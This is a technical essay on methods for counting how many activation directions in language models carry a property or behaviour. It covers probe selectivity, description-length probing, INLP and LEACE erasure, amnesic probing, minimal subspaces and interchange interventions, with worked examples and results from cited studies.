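The neural network scores slightly higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can also memorise nearly all the random ones. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowered its score by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the random ones, so a rank limit can make a probe more trustworthy as well as provide a count of directions.

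Selectivity depends on the choice of control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, to measure how much the probe decodes beyond position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, to test whether the probe can tell successes from failures at the same point. With the second control, average selectivity, measured as a difference in AUROC, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

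A control can also be too easy to pass. Jiang shuffled labels between whole sequences, so there was no rule to carry over to new data. In tracking whether a running count is odd or even, the control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent accuracy, while the real probes were almost perfect. This control helps catch leaks and mistakes in the pipeline, but selectivity here is just accuracy above chance, and the control doesn't test for memorised associations like those in Hewitt and Liang's control.

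*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy and takes a high value as a sign that the activations encode the property. Treating low selectivity as a sign of a bad probe has a known problem. The activations contain the word's identity, which helps a probe predict random tags, so part of the control accuracy comes from the activations and not from the probe. Control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing that helps with random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same study suggested otherwise.

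Neither kind of control shows whether the activations add any information beyond the text of the prompt. Kazei checked this by training simple classifiers on features of the question, such as its words and length. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe that separated refusals from wrong answers beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 points. The probe that predicted whether the answer would be correct beat the best classifier by only 2.4 points, which was within the noise.

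### Charging the probe for its complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. If both sides had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits. That is one bit at probability 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. The receiver doesn't have the probe, so the code length must also account for communicating it.

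Voita and Titov calculated the full cost in two ways. The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly, and charges less for weights that don't need to be precise. Its length is

KL(β‖α) − average of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where α is a distribution over the weights that both sides agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures in bits how far training has moved one from the other. The average is over weights drawn from β.

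In the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left. Because both train the probe themselves, the sender never has to transmit its weights. A probe that learns the task from few examples encodes the later blocks in fewer bits.

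On ELMo's first layer, a large neural probe got 97.5 percent of the real tags right and 91.9 percent of the random ones. The variational code lengths differed much more, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. For the word embeddings below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, 96.3 percent against 93.7, but they still took 267 kilobits compared with 163 for the real ones. The probe could learn the random tags, but only with a much more complicated set of weights.

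Description length also depends less than accuracy does on arbitrary choices such as the probe's size and random seed. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and depths on the word embeddings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones with eight of the probes, but description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by description length stayed the same.

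The two remedies can disagree. For parts of speech, ELMo's second layer does better than its first on selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0 with a linear probe) but worse on description length (103 kilobits against 85). Selectivity is lower when word identity is easy to read from a layer, even if grammatical information is also easy to read, so the two measures can rank layers differently even when both are calculated correctly.

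Description length also doesn't give a number of directions. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) get closer by treating the weights of a description-length probe as the subspace for a task. But those weights have one column for each class, so the number of classes again sets only an upper limit on the number of directions. The researchers point out that matrices of the same size can differ in rank.

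One could choose the k that gives the shortest total code, which would replace an arbitrary margin with the number of bits needed to encode the extra weights. However, a better fit saves more bits with every label sent, while the number of bits needed for the weights grows much more slowly. The best k would therefore tend to rise with dataset size, so two studies could compare their counts only if they used similar amounts of data.

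### Flat curves and arbitrary margins

The count is well determined when accuracy rises steeply with k and then levels off, as it does for parts of speech in ELMo's first layer. With a linear classifier, Hernandez and Andreas got 94 percent accuracy from five dimensions and 97 percent from the full activation. Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe was within 0.2 points of their full one. Tightening the margin from five points to 0.2 points therefore raises the upper bound on the count from five to ten.

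Many curves have no such bend. Kazei varied the number of principal components given to the probe from 4 to 64, and the best accuracy for each property stayed within a 5-point range. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared 64 components with the full activations of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. AUROC for telling rhetorical questions from genuine ones changed by less than one point.

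These results show that choosing 16 or 64 components did little harm, but not that either property has 16, 64 or 4 dimensions. Both studies chose the components by variance, so the sweeps measure how many high-variance components it takes to contain a good direction. A learned projection might need fewer. Each of these probes scores a yes-or-no property along one direction, so its rank is one however many components are kept. Yao, Anand and colleagues made the comparison only for the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which is a single direction by definition.

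Here is an invented curve of the kind that causes trouble. The unlimited probe has an accuracy of 92.0 percent.

| k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy (%) | 78.0 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.5 |

A margin of either five or two points gives k = 4, a margin of one point gives k = 32, and a margin of half a point gives k = 64. Reducing the margin from two points to one multiplies the count by eight.

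Sampling error makes this worse. With 500 held-out examples, an accuracy of 91 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing two probes on the same examples is more precise, but if they disagree on 5 percent of the examples, the standard error of the difference is still about one point. So 500 examples are too few to reliably distinguish k = 4 from k = 32 on this curve, even though they count as different results under a one-point margin.

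The meaning of a margin also depends on how far the probe's accuracy is above chance. If chance is 50 percent, five points is a ninth of that distance for a probe that reaches 95 percent and all of it for one that reaches 55. Expressing the margin as a share of accuracy above chance corrects for this. But if the curve is flat, with no clear bend, k still depends on the margin chosen. In that case it's better to publish the whole curve, with error bars, and give the range of k that reasonable margins allow, which is less satisfying than a single number but much harder to misread. For the invented curve, that range is somewhere between 4 and 64.

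### What a probe count can claim

If a probe with k directions succeeds, an observer needs at most k directions to read the property, given the same labels, kind of data, type of classifier and margin. Better training might produce a successful probe with fewer directions.

As with gender in BERT, the property may also be readable from directions outside the probe's subspace. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), retrained probes still identified a text's language with at least 99.7 percent accuracy after every deletion tested, including deletions of 100 dimensions chosen to capture language.

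Two probes can each need only one direction to read a property and still use different directions. Yao, Anand and colleagues trained probes for rhetorical questions on posts from Twitter and from Reddit. Each probe used one direction and worked reasonably well on the other dataset, with an AUROC of around 0.7 to 0.8. But the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4, and the probes often ranked different questions as the most rhetorical. The Reddit probe gave higher scores to questions that organise a long argument, and the Twitter probe to short remarks phrased as questions. It would therefore be misleading to summarise both results as "one direction for rhetorical questions".

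A probe count also doesn't show whether the model uses a property, since a property can be readable but unused, like c in the three-coordinate example. Hernandez and Andreas tested use separately, by deleting from BERT's last layer the three dimensions that distinguish types of verb. BERT got worse at choosing verb forms that agree with their subjects, while its choice of nouns hardly changed. This suggests that BERT uses those dimensions.

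## How many directions must be removed before the behaviour goes?

Hernandez and Andreas deleted a fixed set of three dimensions from BERT and measured the damage. To count how many directions must be removed, researchers instead keep deleting them until either a newly trained probe can no longer detect the property or the model can no longer do its task.

### Delete, retrain, repeat

The usual procedure is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from activations. It has four steps.

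1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights form a matrix W, with one row for each class, or a single row for a yes-or-no property.
2. Delete the subspace that the rows of W span. What remains lies in the nullspace of W, the set of vectors for which Wh = 0, so this probe now gives every activation the same scores.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

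For a yes-or-no property, each round deletes one direction, so the removal count is the number of rounds. With more classes, a round can delete up to one direction per class, and the removal count is the total rank of the deletions.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender directions from word embeddings in rounds, using words that lean male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, with 54 percent accuracy after ten rounds, and no better than chance after 35. Removing ten hand-picked differences instead, such as the one between "she" and "he", only lowered accuracy to 81 percent. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

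INLP only prevents linear probes from recovering the information. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network could still classify words into the two groups with 85 percent accuracy. Even for linear probes, "dozens to hundreds" is the number of directions INLP deleted, which can be many more than necessary.

### Why INLP takes so many rounds

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1 equally often, and an activation holds two noisy copies of it, h₁ = y + e₁ and h₂ = y + e₂. The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear probe weights the less noisy h₁ four times as heavily as h₂ and predicts y correctly 87 percent of the time.

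The first round of INLP deletes the direction (4, 1)/√17. This leaves only the perpendicular direction, (1, −4)/√17, where the two copies of the label partly cancel, so a new probe is right 65 percent of the time. The second round deletes this direction too, and nothing is left, so the removal count is two.

Deleting the single direction (1, 1)/√2 would have been enough. This leaves only the difference h₁ − h₂, which equals e₁ − e₂ and doesn't contain the label. The direction (1, 1) points along the difference between the average activations when y is +1 and when y is −1. Deleting (0, 1, 1)/√2 hid the label in the earlier three-coordinate example for the same reason.

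Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction, can take more rounds than necessary, especially when an activation contains many noisy copies of the label. If an activation has 100 entries, each equal to the label plus independent noise of a different size, INLP with ideal probes needs 100 rounds to reach exact chance. Deleting the difference between the average activations for the two labels achieves this by removing only one direction. INLP is slower because a good probe gives less weight to noisier entries, so deleting its direction leaves some of the difference between the averages behind.

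### Erasing a property in one step

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that this shortcut works in general. If every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess, or a lower value of any other loss that is convex in the probe's scores. The converse is also true.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have on that class's average activation. If all classes share the same average, the probe can therefore do no better than giving every activation the same scores. The other half shows that if two averages differ, a probe can get a lower cross-entropy than any constant guess by putting a little weight on the difference.

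The averages of K classes differ along at most K − 1 independent directions, so deleting K − 1 directions is always enough to remove the differences between them. For a yes-or-no property, one direction is enough.

The LEACE method also keeps the change to the activations as small as possible. Its formula is

h − S⁻¹PS(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps the part that lies along the (rescaled) differences between classes, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. The method then subtracts the result from h. (If the activations don't vary along every direction, a pseudoinverse replaces S⁻¹.)

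For a yes-or-no property, this simplifies to

h − δ · (w·(h − μ))/(w·δ)

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and w is the direction of a least-squares probe. LEACE uses the probe's direction to measure how much to subtract, and the difference between the averages as the direction to subtract along. In the example with two noisy copies, this changes the activation by a mean squared distance of 3.6, compared with 4.5 for an ordinary projection that deletes (1, 1)/√2. Both remove the label completely.

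In a real model, the number of directions removed can depend heavily on the method. *LEACE* reports that its method deleted 17 dimensions in BERT for 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a probe could still read the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. In word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that deleting one direction, the difference between averages, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less, though INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

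The guarantee is limited even for linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when its average is the same in both groups. For example, a score might always be 0 for one group, while for the other it is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 the rest of the time, so both groups average 0. A probe trained with cross-entropy would give this score no weight, but a threshold at −0.5 would classify 95 percent of the examples correctly if the groups are the same size. A study that reports "chance" should therefore state which measure it used.

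### Two correct counts of different things

INLP and LEACE can give counts of 360 and 17, or of hundreds and one, and both can be correct because they count different things. INLP counts the directions it removes, probe by probe, before the next probe fails. That number depends on how noise is spread over the activations, how researchers train the probes and how close to chance the last probe must be. LEACE counts the independent differences between the classes' average activations.

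The number of directions that LEACE or INLP removes is not a good measure of how complicated a property is inside a model. LEACE's count is always one for a readable yes-or-no property, however elaborate the representation, and the same is true of the rank of a linear probe. INLP's count varies between models, but part of that variation comes from the noise around the property.

Sometimes the counts also differ because the methods have different goals. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, whereas LEACE needs one direction for gender. They trained each classifier on biographies from a single profession because they wanted to hide gender within each profession as well as across the whole dataset. Making the average activations for men and women equal across the dataset, as LEACE does, doesn't guarantee this. Even so, deleting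 the difference between those averages within each of the 28 professions would take at most 28 directions, far fewer than 300.

### From decoding to damage

Erasing a property from a model's activations can test whether the model uses that property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this test in *Amnesic Probing*. They ran INLP on BERT's last layer until a probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

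The table shows the results for six grammatical properties. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94 percent.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy after (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
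| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries much better than always guessing the most common label, which would be right about 59 percent of the time, but deleting them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of a property that BERT uses, because deleting it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by only about 4.

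The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop from 94 to 7 percent suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 leaves very little information of any kind, and random deletions did almost as much damage. The count is also questionable, because Elazar and colleagues counted one direction per class per round. When they repeated the experiment with hidden words, they counted 820 directions for grammatical relations. A 768-dimensional space can't have that many independent directions, so the rank of the deleted subspace must have been lower than 820.

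Random deletions control for the number of directions removed, but not for other information the chosen directions contain. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its final step. If INLP had removed only the property, this should have restored the model's accuracy. Accuracy returned to at least 92 percent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 percent.

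An average can also hide large differences between types of word. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT predicted content words in place of some function words, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

### Different erasures, different damage

Erasing a property by deleting fewer dimensions can change where the model appears to use it. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP affected word prediction most at layer 6, while the LEACE method had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP deleted hundreds of dimensions, so it is hard to know how much of its effect at layer 6 had to do with part of speech.

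Even when a linear erasure at one layer is complete, later layers may still recover the property. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Later layers can probably turn nonlinear traces of the property back into a form that a linear probe can detect.

One remedy is to erase the property at every layer in order, fitting each erasure to the activations that the previous ones have already changed. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing and applies it to part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia models. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older method, SAL, targets the same differences between classes but doesn't adjust for correlations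 between features. It raised the error to 3.24 bits, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. A researcher relying on SAL would therefore greatly overstate how much the model depends on part of speech, and couldn't detect this from the number of directions deleted.

Preliminary evidence from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, also suggests that a probe's own direction is a poor choice for interventions. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, swapped the part of the activation along a candidate gender direction between sentences such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is". Using the probe's direction changed the model's predictions only slightly. A direction chosen because deleting it stops linear classifiers from detecting gender worked much better, even on some French sentences. But Fabien later added that deleting gender directions didn't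 consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

### Deleting one direction without checking

Deleting only the direction of a single probe can leave a spare copy of the property behind, as in the three-coordinate example, whether or not the model uses that copy. Many studies do this instead of using INLP or LEACE. They take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the property and a negligible drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because both assume that the deletion removed the property.

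Jiang trained small four-layer models with 128-dimensional activations to find out how often the assumption fails. The models included transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. Each model learned to track one of three things: whether a count was odd or even (parity), the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, or how deeply brackets nest. Five architectures with four seeds per task made 60 runs. In 58 of them, a new probe trained after one direction was deleted had an accuracy within 0.02 of that measured before the deletion.

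Deleting every direction that the probe used, up to K − 1 for K classes, didn't hide the property either. LEACE also deletes up to K − 1 directions, but afterwards no linear probe does better than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE. Deleting a few directions can therefore be a good test of whether a model needs linearly readable information, provided that a newly trained probe fails afterwards.

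Jiang describes two further ways that deleting a single direction can mislead. One arises because researchers often rescale every entry of the activations to the same variance before they train a probe. When they convert the probe's weights back to the original scale, entries that hardly vary get very large weights, and the resulting direction may carry almost no variance. In a pretrained Mamba model tested on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it reduced the model's performance by 0.02 percent, but this small drop is not evidence that the model didn't need parity information.

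The choice of layer can also mislead, because a study that tests only the layer with the most accurate probe could easily miss the layer where deleting a direction does the most harm. In pretrained Mamba, a probe for nesting depth was most accurate in the last layer, at 99 percent, but deleting its direction there reduced performance by less than 1 percent. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier reduced performance by 46 percent. In Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, deletion also did the most harm in a layer before the one where the probe was most accurate.

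### When the task fails before the probe does

Jiang then ran INLP on the small models and deleted the whole subspace it found while the models ran. Relative loss is one minus the recovery, so 0 means no damage and 1 means performance fell to chance. On parity and rearrangements, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 0.04.

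The paper gives losses of at most 5 percent for single probe directions on these two tasks, which makes the contrast look very large. However, a separate comparison in an appendix lists 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer on parity. The contrast is probably real, but its exact size is unclear.

These experiments show that the two stopping points can be far apart. In Mamba-2, preventing a fresh probe from decoding parity took 66 deletions on average, but the model had already lost 97.5 percent of its above-chance performance after 32. If "the behaviour goes" means that the model can no longer do the task, removing the behaviour took at most about half as many deletions as preventing decoding.

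The opposite happened only once, in a Mamba run. Deleting 23 directions brought the accuracy of a newly trained parity probe almost to chance, yet the model did the task as well as before. This is odd because the deletions were in the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer. The probe may have missed a signal that the output layer could still use.

For refusal, the number of directions that represent the behaviour can differ from the number needed to steer it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, although several different directions worked about equally well. They also found that even five directions were too few to control refusals in general.

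### What happens in larger models

Jiang fine-tuned pretrained models with 768-dimensional activations on parity and on nesting depth, then repeated the test. INLP could delete at most 256 directions. The table gives averages over four seeds, with standard deviations where they matter most.

| Task | Model | Directions deleted | Fresh probe, before and after (%) | Relative loss | Loss from random subspace |
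|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 ± 78 | 98.1, 53.8 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 ± 2 | 98.0, 63.5 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Nesting depth | Pythia-160M | 256 ± 0 | 98.5, 42.0 | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Nesting depth | Mamba-130M | 256 ± 0 | 98.7, 49.2 | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |

Most of these counts reflect the procedure's limit of 256 deletions rather than a property of the models, because only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within that limit. Chance is 50 percent for parity and about 9 percent for nesting depth, so a great deal of information about nesting was still readable when INLP stopped. The true INLP counts for nesting depth are above 256, but these data don't show by how much.

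The mean count of 140 for Pythia on parity is also misleading. The mean and standard deviation are consistent with three runs that finished after roughly 100 deletions and a fourth that hit the limit of 256, in which case no run had a count near 140. When some runs hit a limit, it's better to report each run separately, or at least to give the median and the number of runs that didn't finish.

The losses on parity are more informative than the counts. Both models lost most of their performance, while random subspaces of the same size did almost no damage, so the directions INLP found mattered more than arbitrary ones. Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds, since a complete erasure might do more harm. That is reasonable for the damage done by INLP, but INLP can also delete useful information unrelated to parity, so some of the loss may not reflect the model's reliance on parity. Random subspaces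 don't rule this out, because they are unlikely to contain the same information. Repeating the test with LEACE, which would delete one direction for parity, would help separate the two effects.

The evidence for nesting depth in Pythia is weaker. Deleting a random subspace already caused a loss of 0.42, because 256 directions are a third of the layer. The small transformer had the same problem. After 100 of its 128 possible deletions, the loss was 0.93 with INLP and 0.59 with random directions. After 32 deletions, it was 0.83 with INLP and only 0.04 with random directions. The smaller deletion did slightly less damage but gave much better evidence that the model depended on the directions INLP had found.

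## How few directions can be kept with the behaviour intact?

A model may hold spare copies of a property, so breaking a behaviour can require deleting many more directions than the model needs to produce it. Keeping only a few directions at one layer avoids this problem, because deleting the rest also removes any spare copies among them.

### The minimal viable subspace method

Kean and Boix-Adsera search for these directions one layer at a time.

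1. Run the model on neutral text unrelated to the task, and average the layer's activations over all token positions. This gives μ.
2. Choose a rank k and a starting set of k perpendicular directions, the columns of U.
3. Run the model on a batch of 16 task prompts. At every token position, replace the activation h with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Compare the altered model's next-token probabilities with those of the untouched model, and adjust U to bring them closer. Do this for 1,600 batches.
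5. Measure the altered model's accuracy on new prompts.
6. Repeat for other values of k, and report the smallest one that preserves enough of the accuracy.

The comparison in step 4 uses the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the untouched model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. It is 0 when the two models' probabilities are the same. If the untouched model gives an answer probability 1 and the altered model gives it 1/2, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The target is the untouched model's output, so the search doesn't require the correct answers.

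"Enough" in step 6 refers to recovery, which is

(accuracy with only the subspace kept − chance) / (accuracy of the untouched model − chance)

The retention count is the smallest rank whose recovery reaches a chosen threshold, so it means little without that threshold. Recovery is unreliable when the unmodified model barely beats chance. Qwen3-8B gets 54 percent on a pattern-completion task where guessing gets 50, so one percentage point of accuracy changes its recovery by 0.25. Kean and Boix-Adsera don't interpret Qwen's results on that task.

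### Two directions in Qwen, one in Gemma

The main task was to judge short arguments. Each prompt gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 if the conclusion must follow and 2 if it doesn't. For example, "the lamp is red" doesn't follow from "if the lamp is red, it is hot" and "the lamp is hot". Kean and Boix-Adsera tested the subspaces on new content, on phrasings of the rule that the search had never used, and on made-up words.

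Two directions from layer 22 were enough for Qwen3-8B, and one direction from layer 21 was enough for Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three tests was 0.97 to 0.99 before any change and 0.96 to 0.99 with only the subspace kept, a recovery of about 0.98 or more. Deleting the subspace instead lowered accuracy to 0.50 or 0.51.

Deleting the subspace hardly affected performance on factual questions, word recall, one-digit multiplication or the prediction of ordinary text, but keeping only the subspace ruined it on all of these. Both changes hurt multi-step deduction, as expected if it needs directions both inside and outside the subspace.

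### How much can pass through two directions?

Projecting onto two directions leaves two numbers at every token position, so with a 70-token prompt, the later layers receive 140 numbers that depend on the prompt. They can combine these numbers across positions, and each number can take many values. When Kean and Boix-Adsera plotted the activations within rank-2 subspaces, Qwen's separated into valid and invalid arguments, while Gemma's formed clusters for the different argument forms. A low retention count therefore doesn't show that the later layers need little information.

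The count also depends on the layer, and the rank needed for logic generally fell with depth in both models. By layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, linear probes could classify arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly. The rank likely fell because early layers must carry the rule, the fact and the conclusion, whereas later ones mainly need the yes-or-no verdict, which one direction can represent. Gemma's clusters suggest that its subspace holds somewhat more than the verdict. Still, I think "two directions carry the result of the inference" is a safer reading than Kean and Boix-Adsera's "core machinery for logic".

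Near the end of the model, the subspace may encode only the answer format. When Kean and Boix-Adsera deleted the rank-2 subspace at the last Qwen layer they tested, accuracy on two-choice factual questions fell to 0 percent if the answers were labelled 1 and 2, but was unaffected if the same answers were labelled A and B. The deleted directions evidently help the model choose between the characters "1" and "2", whatever the question is. The effect was weaker in Gemma.

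The answer format can't explain the result at layer 22, because deleting the subspace there left word recall intact, and that task also uses the labels 1 and 2. But the tasks overlapped more in later layers. When only the two logic directions were kept, Qwen could again tell sentences from nonsense at layer 26 and recall words at layer 30.

### A failed search doesn't mean the rank is too low

The smallest rank found is an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller subspace that also works. The search failed badly in Qwen's earlier layers, 6 to 14, where the divergence stayed near ln 2 at every rank tested, as if the altered model were guessing. Someone could easily mistake this failure for evidence that logic needs more directions in those layers than the search allowed.

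The problem appears to come from Qwen's oversized coordinates, one of which holds nearly all the variance from layer 6 onward. Kean and Boix-Adsera fixed two coordinates inside the retained subspace and searched only for the remaining k − 2 directions. This cut the divergence at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034. Fixing one coordinate cut it only to 0.26, and fixing four or eight was no better than fixing two.

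The count k includes the fixed coordinates, which is fair. But if a model needs those coordinates for almost any text, its retention count for logic partly reflects what the model needs to work at all.

Searches that started from random directions got stuck at most layers, while those that started within the top 2,048 principal components did not. A study that reports the number of directions kept should therefore also report how the search started and whether it converged.

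### Transplanting part of an activation

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested sufficiency without replacing the rest of the activation with an average. They asked six open-weight models to count identical items in a sequence, and then tried to transplant the answer from a "donor" prompt into a "base" prompt with a different count. At the final token, they replaced the base activation with

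h_base + UUᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

This replaces the part of the base activation inside the subspace with the donor's and leaves the rest unchanged. The transplant succeeds if the model's answer now starts with the donor's first token.

Dai and Fan chose the subspace by averaging the activations for each count and taking the principal components of those averages. At the last layer they tested, transplanting 2 to 16 components achieved half of the transfer from transplanting the whole activation, and 8 to 32 achieved 90 percent. Random subspaces within the same span needed the span's full rank, between 30 and 74. The table also shows how many of 20 answers survived when they deleted the top 16 components instead.

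| Model | Components for 90% of full transfer | Rank of the span | Answers surviving deletion (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 37 | 6 |
| gemma-4-26b | 8 | 74 | 6 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 32 | 53 | 12 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 16 | 41 | 8 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 16 | 30 | 16 |

The counts are all powers of two, which suggests that Dai and Fan doubled the size at each test. If so, the smallest sufficient number behind a reported 16 could be anywhere from 9 to 16. Llama provides the clearest example of a subspace that is sufficient but not necessary. Sixteen components carried 90 percent of the transfer, but removing them left 16 of the 20 answers intact.

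The direction a linear readout used to recover the count did much worse. The readout explained at least 94 percent of the variance in the true count on held-out data, but transplanting along its direction never transferred the answer in any of the six models. Deleting that direction left all 20 answers intact.

The figures of 8 to 32 directions probably describe how these models write out a number more than how they count. Dai and Fan built another subspace from the output weights of the answer tokens, and it transferred every donor's answer in five of the six models. The same happened when the models merely copied a number or looked one up in a list. Dai and Fan add that algebra partly guarantees this success, because a change along a token's output weights directly changes that token's score.

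### A rank chosen without looking at behaviour

The number of directions kept can also be very large. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description whose word the model had to supply. They then looked for a subspace shared by the middle and late layers.

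Their method, generalised canonical correlation analysis, finds patterns across concepts that many layers share. Some agreement arises by chance, so they used a permutation test to decide how many patterns to keep. They shuffled the concepts separately within each layer, which destroys any real correspondence between layers, and repeated this 500 times. They then ranked the patterns by strength and kept each one that was stronger than 95 percent of the shuffled patterns at the same rank.

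The selected subspace had about 1,180 of the 8,192 activation dimensions in Llama-3.1-70B and about 1,537 of the 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. When only this subspace was kept, Llama performed almost as well as before at most layers. Deleting the subspace lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 at the worst-affected layers, which means its probability fell to about a third or less. Xu and colleagues interpret the performance that remained after the deletion as a sign of partial redundancy.

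This number can hardly be compared with the two directions for logic in Qwen3-8B. The permutation test selects directions that layers share, whether or not they are needed for the task, and the task here is to name one of many concepts rather than choose between two labels. The test also could not have selected a rank above 1,854, the number of concepts in the database, however wide the model was.

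Xu and colleagues also tried ranks from 64 to 2,048 in Llama. Larger subspaces preserved more performance, which came close to normal at about 1,180, the rank selected by the test. That rank is a reasonable choice for subspaces built this way, but a search aimed at behaviour might find a much smaller subspace that works. In Qwen2.5-3B, the selected subspaces would have covered three quarters of the space, and random ones of the same size often did as well or better, so this result is weak evidence that the selected directions matter.

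### Learning a subspace by swapping

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the same formula as Dai and Fan's transplant, but learns the subspace from its effect on the model's output. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes the version with a single direction. It needs pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "is" and "are".

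1. Start with a random direction.
2. Run the model on one prompt, but set the activation's value along that direction to its value from the other prompt.
3. Adjust the direction to make the other prompt's answer more likely, with the model's weights frozen.
4. Repeat over many pairs, then test the direction on pairs that played no part in the training.

The minimal viable subspace method also uses this formula, but replaces the base activation with the average μ. Both methods keep one prompt's values inside the subspace and differ in how they fill the rest. The average contains no competing answer, but another prompt may, so a subspace can pass a retention test and fail a swap. For example, suppose a model adds two copies of a label, each +1 or −1, and answers with the sign of the sum. Keeping only one copy and setting the other to 0 preserves every answer. Swapping only one copy between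 prompts with different labels makes the sum 0, which gives no answer.

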